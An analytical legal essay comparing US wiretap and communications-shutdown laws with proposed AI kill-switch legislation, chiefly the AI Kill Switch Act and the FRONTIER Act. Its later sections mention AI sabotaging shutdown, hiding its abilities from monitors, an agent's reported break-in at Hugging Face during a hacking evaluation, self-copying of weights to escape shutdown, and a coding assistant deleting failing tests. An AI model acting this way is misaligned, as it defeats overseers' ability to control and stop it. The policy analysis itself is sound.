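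Blaze's claim that CALEA made the hack possible goes further than the public evidence, because the FCC attributes the break-ins to known weaknesses that companies could have fixed. Senator Ron Wyden blames the companies' negligent security and accuses CISA of hiding a 2022 report on it, according to The National Law Review. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that carriers keep sensitive wiretap information in networks that hackers can enter and that CALEA requires them to maintain the equipment that handles it.

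The police can point to practical benefits. A New York official told the Inspector General's auditors that his agency could start a tap on a mobile phone within a day, whereas data from a tap had once taken up to several weeks to arrive. He added that carriers could run more taps at once. Limited capacity had been the largest problem in the FBI's 1994 survey. Officials have told Congress that evidence from electronic surveillance led to 3,674 arrests in one year, though that total includes taps that would have worked without CALEA. Repealing CALEA would not entirely remove the security risk, because courts could still order carriers to help with wiretaps, and manufacturers would still build wiretapping functions for countries that require them.

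The benefits to police are better documented than the harm from the mandate itself, but the two are hard to compare because police see the gains in individual cases, while a single intrusion can expose a large part of the population and remain secret for months.

### Who must secure the network

On 15 January 2025 the FCC ruled that section 105 requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone, including hackers. The section says that a carrier "shall ensure" that nobody starts an unauthorised tap at its switches, and the FCC reasoned that a carrier cannot ensure this if outsiders can get into its systems. It also relied on the fact that Congress had dropped narrower wording from a draft.

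The ruling took effect immediately. In it, the FCC said that carriers were unlikely to comply without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Carriers would have to take these precautions across the whole company, because an intruder could enter through an office computer or a supplier and move from there to the switch. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required a wider group of communications companies to adopt security plans and certify them every year.

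Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and EPIC, the privacy group, opposed them. By then the FCC had a new chairman, Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January. On 20 November 2025 the commissioners voted two to one to rescind the ruling and drop the proposed rules. Their order gave several reasons:

- The FCC can enforce rules it has made under CALEA, but only courts can enforce the Act's own words.
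- Section 105 covers interception "within its switching premises", and the ruling had covered the whole company.
- Interception means capturing communications as they travel, while the precautions also protected stored data.
- The ruling put the same vague duty on every carrier, regardless of its size or risk.
- The FCC had not asked for public comment, and carriers had since agreed to fix known weaknesses faster, review access to their systems and share information about threats.

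The objection about enforcement is strong, because even EPIC could point only to the FCC's power to make rules as the basis for action under CALEA. But that objection is a reason to make rules, and the FCC abandoned the ones it had just proposed. The words "switching premises" also make a company-wide duty hard to defend, although the January ruling was right that intruders rarely start at the switch. The argument about stored data is weaker, because a password that protects a switch from illegal taps is still needed even if it also protects a customer database.

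Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that voluntary cooperation would not stop state-backed hackers and that the existing security requirements the majority listed had not addressed the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used. The majority declined her proposal to improve the January measures through public comment. The trade associations welcomed the vote, saying in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) that it would let companies respond quickly to complex threats.

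The reversal left the FCC's 1999 rules in place. When the FCC adopted those rules, it confirmed that section 105 requires each carrier to ensure that only lawful interceptions occur on its premises. Carriers therefore still have that duty, but the FCC has not adopted CALEA rules that specify the technical precautions they must take against hackers.

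## Other mandated functions and government powers to cut off communications

A CALEA wiretap works only while the service is running. Other American laws let officials close a station or switch off a mobile network, and some require manufacturers to build a blocking or disabling function into their products. These laws are closer than CALEA to the shutdown duties that lawmakers have proposed for AI.

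### The President's emergency power

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the President to close communications facilities, under conditions that differ for radio and wire.

Under *47 U.S.C. § 606 War Powers of President*, the President may suspend the FCC's rules for radio stations, close any station and have its equipment removed, or let a government department take it over, if the President considers this necessary for national security or defence. The President must first proclaim a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national ...", unless the aim is to preserve American neutrality. The government must compensate the owners of stations it uses. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) stresses that Congress has no vote on any of this and that no judge has to approve it in advance.

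Congress added the power over wire facilities in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. A report on the proposal in Congress noted that the President had held a similar power in the First World War but that it had lapsed. Roosevelt (1942) invoked the power that March, in an order that quotes its limits. To use it, the President must proclaim a state or threat of war, and the power ends no later than six months after that state or threat does. Congress can end it sooner by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the President's signature. That check may no longer work, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress generally can't change legal rights without sending a measure to the President.

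According to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*, some people read section 706 as giving the President a "kill switch" for the internet. Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group proposed amending the section, but Congress did not pass their bill. The "kill switch" reading is plausible but too simple, because the power depends on the type of network. Mobile networks use radio stations, so a national emergency short of war might be enough to close them. Fibre-optic cables are more naturally classed as wire facilities, which a President can close only in a war or under the threat of one.

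EPIC writes that a July 2012 executive order gave the Department of Homeland Security authority to seize private communications facilities when necessary. A note to section 706 in the U.S. Code suggests that this power is narrower. The order assigned section 706 functions to the White House science office, which can use them only if the President first issues the required proclamations and findings.

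Section 706 lets a President order a company to close a facility, but it contains no capability mandate. The company has no duty under this section to design its network so that it can be closed quickly, or so that one part can be closed without the rest.

Officials understood early that the power could affect speech. The Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Director, Office of Government Reports* (1941) discussed the radio power while the government was studying how it might censor messages. No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment allows a President to close a modern communications network under section 706.

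### Standard Operating Procedure 303

After bombs exploded on London's transport system in July 2005, American authorities shut off mobile service in New York's Lincoln, Holland, Queens and Brooklyn Battery tunnels because they suspected that similar attacks might follow there. They did not warn the carriers or the public, which caused disorder at a time when people most needed their phones, according to NSTAC's *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*. NSTAC is a committee of telecommunications executives that advises the President on national security.

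NSTAC asked for a single process through which carriers would receive decisions that the government had authenticated. In March 2006 the federal government approved Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), which works as follows:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's designee or an official at DHS's operations centre decides that service should stop, either in one place, such as a tunnel or bridge, or across a whole metropolitan area.
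2. The National Coordinating Center (NCC), a federal office that coordinates telecommunications in emergencies, checks that the request is genuine and asks the requester a set of questions about whether a shutdown is necessary.
3. The NCC notifies the carriers in the area, and they cut service.
4. When officials decide that the shutdown is no longer needed, the NCC runs a similar process to restore service.

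Under SOP 303, officials ask carriers to shut off cellular service, and no judge takes part. The D.C. Circuit's opinion, reprinted in EPIC's *Cert Petition Appendix*, describes SOP 303 as a "unified voluntary process", which implies that a carrier may refuse. The procedure's own wording is less clear. The Department of Homeland Security's *NCC Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) 303* gives its purpose as coordinating "requests" to disrupt service, but its first step is headed "Order Received". The department has blacked out much of the rest, so the public can't tell what would happen to a carrier that declined.

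The procedure is mainly meant to stop people from setting off bombs with mobile phones. Officials did not use it after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, according to Benton's *Government Didn't Shut Down Cell Service*.

Bankston (2012), writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that SOP 303 fails the First Amendment's strict requirements for prior restraints because a shutdown would stop the lawful speech of up to millions of people without a court's approval. SOP 303 covers both a citywide shutdown and one in a tunnel where police have found a bomb, and the objection is much stronger against the citywide shutdown.

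#### EPIC v. DHS

EPIC, the privacy research group, asked DHS for the text of SOP 303 in July 2012 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. DHS replied that it could not find any responsive records. After an administrative appeal and a lawsuit, DHS located the document and released a version with nearly everything removed.

EPIC had told the court that the power to shut down a whole network "threatens both freedom of speech and public safety", but the lawsuit was only about whether the public could read the procedure. DHS relied on two exemptions in the Act, one for law enforcement techniques and one for records whose release could endanger "any individual".

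In November 2013, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered DHS to release the document. *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013) held that the first exemption covers techniques for investigating crimes, not for preventing them. It also held that the second exemption required DHS to identify the people at risk with some specificity, and that anyone who might someday be near a bomb was too vague a group.

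In February 2015 the D.C. Circuit reversed his decision, holding that "any individual" can include people nobody could name beforehand. The Justice Department's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015) summarises the two dangers DHS had described. Bombers who knew the procedure might find a way around it. They might also copy the verification methods, impersonate officials, and shut down or restart a network themselves. The second danger is more relevant to any shutdown capability, since anyone who can pass as an authorised person can use it.

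DHS released some more passages in July 2015, and the district court ruled that the agency need not release any others. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016. None of these courts decided whether SOP 303 is lawful, whether a carrier must obey it or whether using it would violate the First Amendment.

### The BART cutoff

On 3 July 2011 a police officer of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), which runs trains in and around San Francisco, shot and killed Charles Hill, a homeless man. The officer claimed self-defence. A protest on 11 July disrupted several stations, and activists planned another for 11 August. On the day of the planned protest, BART cut mobile service in four San Francisco stations for three hours. BART controlled the underground equipment that carried the signal, so it did not need a carrier's help.

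BART (2011) explained that the organisers had said they would use mobile devices to coordinate their disruption and to report where BART police were. It feared dangerous crowding on platforms at rush hour. It added that phones still worked outside the stations. In a later letter, BART argued that the cutoff had not affected anyone's First Amendment rights to protest lawfully, because only ticketed passengers and staff may use the platforms and BART allowed protests in other parts of its stations.

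In *No More Cell Phone Censorship on BART*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, Ozer (2011) called BART the first known American government agency to block mobile service to disrupt a political protest. The earlier New York cutoffs were a response to bombs. A legal commentator told the Associated Press (2011) that BART would have to show an immediate threat and restrict expression as little as possible. He added that a court might view a brief cutoff in a small area more favorably.

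BART's argument about platforms addresses only part of the objection. Even if nobody has a right to demonstrate there, other passengers who had done nothing wrong lost the ability to make calls, send messages and read the news. *The BART Cell Phone Shutdown* (2011), a post on the blog of the law review MTTLR, makes a better point for BART. Transit agencies don't have to offer mobile service, so it is unclear whether passengers gain a right to it once an agency does. BART probably could have removed the equipment to save money. Switching it off for three hours because of what particular people were expected to say to each other is much harder to defend, especially when they were protesting against BART's own police.

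No court ruled on the August cutoff. The consumer group Public Knowledge and others petitioned the FCC to declare that local agencies may not interrupt service this way, as Next TV's *Public Knowledge Asks FCC to Clarify BART Cell Phone Service Shutdown* reported. The FCC asked for public comment, including on the constitutional question, but does not appear to have decided it. In December 2011, BART's board adopted a policy that limits cutoffs to public safety emergencies. The ACLU thought the policy imperfect but concluded that it would not have allowed the August cutoff.

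### California's court-order rule

In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), the California Supreme Court rejected a rule that made telephone companies disconnect a customer whenever police claimed the line was being used for crime. It held that police must first persuade a magistrate, and that the customer must have a prompt chance to contest the decision. The court relied on due process rather than free speech.

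After the BART cutoff, the state legislature wrote a similar rule for area-wide cutoffs. It passed a first version in 2012 that did not become law, enacted one in 2013, and moved the rule to the penal code in 2017. California's *Penal Code section 11471* bars government bodies from interrupting a communication service to prevent its illegal use or to protect public safety, and bars providers from doing so at a government body's request, unless an exception applies.

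The statute normally allows an interruption only with a court order. The judge must find probable cause that someone is using or will use the service for an unlawful purpose, and that serious and immediate danger will follow unless officials act at once. The interruption must also be narrowly tailored to avoid infringing protected speech, so the judge must consider free speech before the cutoff, even if nobody affected has complained.

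Two exceptions allow officials to act without waiting:

- They may cut service in an extreme emergency that involves immediate danger of death or great bodily injury, if there is no time to get an order first. The California Penal Code's *Section 11475* (2019) requires them to apply to a court within six hours if possible, and within 24 hours at the latest.
- A senior police officer may have a provider cut off someone who is holding hostages, or who has barricaded himself in and is resisting arrest by force, so that he can talk only to the police.

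The law explicitly covers transit districts, so BART would now need an order for a cutoff like the one in 2011. BART would have struggled to use the emergency exception, because it knew about the protest beforehand and feared crowding that might become deadly but had not yet put anyone in immediate danger. A judge would probably have asked why BART couldn't close the platforms instead.

California Penal Code section 11470 defines a government entity as a state or local body and does not mention federal agencies. The state's rule would therefore apply if California's homeland security adviser requested a shutdown under SOP 303, but a request from DHS in Washington would fall outside the definition. Congress has not passed a similar federal law.

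### Three design mandates

The cutoffs in New York and San Francisco relied on control that carriers and BART already had over their equipment, whereas the mandates below required manufacturers to add a function to consumer products.

| Mandate | What triggers the function | Who must approve each use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip in televisions (1996) | A setting that the viewer chooses | Nobody else | Took effect |
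| Broadcast flag in digital television equipment (2003) | A code that the broadcaster adds to a programme | Nobody | Struck down in 2005 before it took effect |
| Disabling function in California smartphones (2014) | A command from the phone's authorised user | Nobody else, but officials who want to use it to cut off service need a court order or an emergency | Took effect |

#### The V-chip

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress required new televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to let viewers block all programmes with a given rating. A parent chooses which ratings to block and sets a password. The broadcaster sends a programme's rating with the picture, and the television blocks the programme if the parent has blocked that rating. The FCC required this function, known as the V-chip, in half of new models by July 1999 and in all of them by January 2000.

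The Act gave the television industry a year to devise its own programme ratings, and the FCC could have an advisory committee recommend a system only if the industry failed. The industry produced a system, which the FCC accepted in 1998. This avoided the most obvious free speech problem, that of officials deciding which programmes are violent or indecent, but the threat of a government system still put pressure on the industry to act.

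In *Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. FCC* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that cable companies put "patently offensive" programmes from certain channels on a separate channel and block it until a customer asked for it in writing. It did so partly because Congress had since adopted less restrictive methods, including the V-chip. The Court did not decide whether those methods were themselves lawful, and no court appears to have done so since. But the comparison supports the V-chip's lawfulness, because viewers who don't use it receive everything as before.

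#### The broadcast flag

The broadcast flag was a digital code in a television signal that marked a programme as not to be redistributed, for example over the internet. In November 2003 the FCC adopted rules that would have required new receiving equipment to comply with the flag from July 2005. Viacom, which owned CBS, had threatened to stop broadcasting in high definition without such protection, according to Next TV's *Court Won’t Salute FCC’s Broadcast Flag*.

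Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers sued. In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commissions*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, summarised their argument that the rule would dictate the design of televisions, computers, iPods and phones for years. The libraries also complained that the rule would stop schools and libraries from copying and sharing material that copyright law allows them to use.

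The FCC could not point to a statute that authorised the rule, so it relied on its "ancillary jurisdiction", an implied power to regulate matters that Congress has not specifically assigned to it. The FCC can use this power only if the subject falls within its general authority over wire and radio communication and the rule is reasonably ancillary to a duty that Congress has given it.

In May 2005 the D.C. Circuit unanimously struck down the rules because they failed the first condition. The FCC's general authority covers the transmission of communications and the equipment used for it. The flag affected a television only after the transmission was complete, when a viewer tried to copy or forward the program. The court remarked that the FCC had never before claimed "such sweeping authority" in its seventy years.

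Judge Edwards wrote the broadcast flag opinion, and Judge Sentelle joined it. A year later they split over whether CALEA covered broadband. In the broadcast flag case, the judges had no express grant of FCC power to interpret, but CALEA's substantial replacement provision gave the FCC some power to extend the statute to new services, and they disagreed over how far that power went.

The law firm note *D.C. Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Television "Broadcast Flag" Regulations* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2005) contrasts the ruling with the FCC's earlier rule that every television must be able to receive UHF channels. Congress had expressly authorised that rule, as it did the V-chip requirement. The FCC lost again in 2013, when it relied on its ancillary power to make rules on how television companies may restrict the copying of programmes. Courthouse News reported that the D.C. Circuit found strong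 signs that Congress had meant to limit the agency's flexibility.

The court decided the case on jurisdiction, without relying on free speech or the libraries' complaint about copying. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that the court did not address the libraries' broader arguments. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether Congress could require a broadcast flag. Supporters later asked Congress to give the FCC the power to require one, but Congress did not.

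#### Smartphones that their owners can disable

Thieves steal phones to resell them, and a phone that nobody else can use is worth much less. The California Legislature's *SB 962* (2014) required smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state to include a way to disable their essential features when someone else has the phone. Those features include calls, text messages and internet access, but not emergency calls. Minnesota had passed a similar law a few months earlier.

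The phone must prompt its owner during setup to turn the function on. A thief must not be able to defeat it by resetting the phone or installing an older operating system, and the owner must be able to reverse its effects if she gets the phone back. She can also turn the function off, and the California Code (2017) allows only her or someone she chooses to do so.

The EFF opposed the bill, partly because police might use the function to silence phones. In response, the legislature applied the court-order rule that followed the BART cutoff to any government request to interrupt service through the function. It did not rely on owners' normal control of the function, because a company that can send a disabling command for an owner may also be able to send one for the police.

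No court appears to have ruled on a free speech challenge to the smartphone law. Such a challenge would be hard to win as long as owners control the function, because an owner who disables her stolen phone does not stop any lawful user from speaking.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1681* (2016), introduced by Jim Cooper, would have required manufacturers or operating system providers to be able to unlock and decrypt smartphones sold in the state. Like CALEA, it would have made companies maintain a capability for police use, but without CALEA's exemption for encryption that the company cannot undo. The bill failed in committee in April 2016.

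## What proposed AI shutdown laws would require

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Like California's failed smartphone bill, it would make companies maintain a capability for the government to use.

The bill has not become law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that Moran, a Republican, now co-chairs a House caucus on AI safety. House Democrats also elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking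 post. But President Trump favours letting the industry police itself, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among lawmakers on which ideas could reach a final bill.

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. Using the market price stops a developer that owns its chips from reporting a lower cost. A company must comply if it meets three tests:

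- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

These tests would leave out a start-up that used $300 million of computing power to train a dangerous model but has sold only $40 million of access to it. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Reed Smith lawyer Nikki Bhargava reads the bill as aimed at model developers and the first companies to build systems on their models, and doesn't expect it to reach ordinary businesses that use a chatbot.

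The revenue test is better read as applying to the company than to each model separately. A company would qualify through its older models and then owe the duty for all its covered systems, since the bill refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity". If the test applied to each model, a model released in 2026 would be exempt for at least its first calendar year, because it earned nothing in 2025. Congress could add a sentence to clarify which reading it intends.

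The Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. The broadband dispute under CALEA was about whether an exemption limited the FCC's power to add new services. This bill avoids that problem by expressly granting the power to update the definitions and making it subject to the non-commercial exemption.

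### The capabilities

The Secretary would also have 90 days to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical capability to:

1. stop inference, meaning stop the model from producing outputs
2. end users' access to the system
3. suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
4. shut the system down

A company that only ended users' access could still run the model for its own staff, which stopping inference would prevent. The bill doesn't define shutting down, so it is unclear whether a company would have to do more than stop inference, such as halt a training run.

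The power to suspend accounts is the broadest, because it covers the risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or merely a breach of the company's terms of service. The bill requires companies to be able to suspend an account the Secretary has identified, but it doesn't clearly require them to do so without an emergency order. Whether they must do so matters for free speech, since an account belongs to a particular person.

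Throttling is not among the bill's four mandatory capabilities, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the bill as requiring companies to be able to throttle their systems. The bill only directs the Secretary to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, including slowing inference, cutting a system's computing power, disabling one of its abilities, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. If a power company used a model to balance its grid, switching to an earlier version might be much safer than shutting the model off.

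Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The bill guarantees companies no minimum time to build the capabilities, although CALEA gave carriers four years and most still missed the deadline. CISA would publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, so the binding rule could come before them.

### Incidents and orders

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

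- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

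The bill sets a minimum level of harm only for unintended conduct. Its examples of lost control are serious, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but its general wording is much wider and could arguably cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. A shutdown in that case would be hard to defend, because the Secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

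Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order may require the company to use any of the four capabilities. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance and report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report, no expiry date for the order and no conditions for lifting it.

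A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not suspend the order during the court case, though the company could ask the court to suspend it. Only the company has this right of review, so a hospital or newspaper that lost access could not challenge the order in court under the bill.

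After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Under CALEA, only a court can impose fines, and the maximum is $10,000 a day. At $20 million a day, a company that barely met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days.

But the bill excuses any violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this provision would excuse a company whose shutdown function failed in an emergency, as long as it repaired the function by that deadline.

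### What the bill leaves out

CALEA leaves the decision to start a wiretap to other laws, which normally require a court order. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary order a shutdown, which a judge can review only afterwards. California's rule on interrupting communications normally requires a judge's approval first.

The bill also has no equivalent of CALEA's ban on law enforcement dictating equipment design, so the Secretary's rule could specify how a company must build its shutdown function. The bill provides no safe harbor for companies that follow an industry standard.

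The government would not reimburse companies for compliance, and companies could not seek an exemption because of the cost. Companies with $500 million in revenue from a single product need less help than small telephone companies did. But Homeland Security would not have the financial reason to limit its demands that CALEA sometimes gives the government.

The bill's most worrying omission is security. CALEA requires a carrier's employee to take a deliberate step before a tap starts at the carrier's switch, and the FCC's rules require staff to check the order. The bill has no similar safeguard against a false order or an intruder who gains control of the shutdown function. Homeland Security argued in the SOP 303 case that impostors could misuse a shutdown procedure.

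### Whether the bill covers the breach that prompted it

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agent had combined its GPT-5.6 Sol model with a more capable unreleased one, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, and Lieu's office said the bill addressed the problems the breach had caused.

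The definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or pushing it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI says the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation" that prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks. If that account is right, the exclusion would have kept Homeland Security from ordering anything in response.

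The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agent had left when it entered Hugging Face's systems. This is a fair argument, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments. The exclusion is sensible because developers need to provoke sabotage in the laboratory without filing a report each time, but it should probably end when a system reaches a computer outside the test.

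A second obstacle, according to Broadband Breakfast, is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and OpenAI had not released one of the models. This objection is weaker if a company that qualifies through its existing products owes the duty for all its covered systems.

Lieu's office also cited a dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

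The bill probably wouldn't have authorised that order either, because finding a way around a model's safeguards is not a covered incident and the Secretary cannot act on a risk alone. If both readings are right, the Secretary could not have used the bill to act in either of the cases its sponsors cite.

### Supporters and critics

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes human control. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers who would otherwise hold back. TechTarget's interview gives this some support, since Bhargava says companies are already asking AI vendors for similar contract provisions.

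Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll doesn't show what voters think of letting the Secretary order a shutdown without a judge.

The Anthropic dispute is better evidence for the sponsors, even though their bill might not have applied to it. The government wanted to restrict some people's access, but everyone lost access, partly because the company had no finer control. Requiring more selective controls would address that problem, but requiring the ability to shut down completely would add little, since Anthropic already had it.

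Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. His objection is persuasive for the Secretary's order, which can come only after an incident, a consultation and a determination. It is not a good reason to oppose requiring a shutdown capability, because a company's own engineers could use it within minutes.

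Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to be safer. That could happen if CISA's standards were weak, but Thierer offers no evidence that companies now compete on their ability to shut systems down.

Thierer adds that American rules could put American companies at a disadvantage. The article in Reason compares AI with commercial drones, a market that it says China came to dominate while American companies faced years of approvals. The comparison is loose because the bill doesn't require approval before a company releases a model. Thierer is right that American law has little power over systems run abroad. The bill's definition isn't limited to American companies, but collecting a fine from a developer with no American assets would be difficult.

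Thierer's strongest objection is that a mandated switch over an information technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Reason reports that Congress abandoned a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch partly because of such fears. The lack of an expiry date or prior judicial approval makes the objection more serious, but Congress could add both and keep the duty to build the capability.

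### Other shutdown laws and proposals

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before training a model that would use more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the operation of any versions the developer controlled. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would also have had to be able to shut off a customer's resources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

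No enacted state law appears to require AI developers to maintain a shutdown capability. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed related laws on the most advanced models. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 imposes duties on operators of AI systems that control critical infrastructure, not on model developers.

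The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines this as a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from specified causes such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

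The procedure protects companies better than the AI Kill Switch Act does:

- The Secretary must normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days.
- The company can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order.
- A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it.
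- The Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed.

The Act covers internal use and doesn't require a prior incident, so it fits a case like the Hugging Face breach better if the risk is large enough. But Trahan's summary doesn't include a duty to build a shutdown function. The two bills would also need to be reconciled, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

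Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Lau and colleagues report that, by 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The European Union's AI Act gives the stop function to the people who use a system. Article 14 will require companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that a human overseer can bring them to a safe halt through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The duty depends on what a system is used for, regardless of the size of the model.

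In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause that would put the duty on data centres, which the Commons debated on 16 June 2026. Under the text in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), ministers could take powers to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it runs, if AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, provide secure channels for receiving orders and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power, and the High Court could cancel requirements or order compensation. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require secure channels or emergency exercises.

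| Proposal or law | Duty to build a stop function | Government power to order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI companies | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | None in the sponsor's summary | Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee, under revision |
| California SB 1047 | Developers and large computing providers | No direct power, though the state could have sued | Vetoed in 2024 |
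| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that make high-risk systems | None in this article | Enacted in 2024 |
| UK new clause 12 | Data centre operators | Ministers, in an AI emergency | Debated in June 2026 |

### What a developer can stop

A shutdown duty works only if the company can reach the running model. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run it, so a developer's control depends on where the copies are.

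When a developer hosts a model, it keeps the weights on its own or rented servers, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can cancel accounts, close the connection or switch off the servers, as Anthropic did when it suspended access in June. But these steps can't undo what the model has already done. If an agent has installed a program on another company's computer, that program may keep running after the model stops. If the agent has copied its own weights to an outside server, switching off the original leaves the copy running.

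A developer may also license a model's weights to a cloud company or a large customer that runs them on its own machines. To stop the model, the developer then relies on its contract or on software that must check in with the developer before the model will run. The developer cannot remotely stop a copy on an isolated network. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a cloud company that earned $500 million from offering another developer's model would probably have to maintain the shutdown capability itself, which makes sense because it controls the servers.

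If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can later close its own service and remove the files, but it cannot switch off copies people have already downloaded. It may not know who has them, and some users will have modified theirs to remove safeguards.

SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to versions the developer controlled, but the AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit. A company that publishes a model's weights and also earns $600 million from hosting the model would be covered and would have to be able to shut the system down. If this duty covers every downloaded copy, the company could never comply, and the bill would in effect ban the open release of its model. If it covers only the company's own servers, the company could easily comply, but the downloaded copies would keep running. The Secretary must consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions, but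 the bill doesn't settle which copies the duty covers. Lieu seems concerned with models whose developers keep the weights private, since he stressed the danger from "closed-weight models" in an August interview, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

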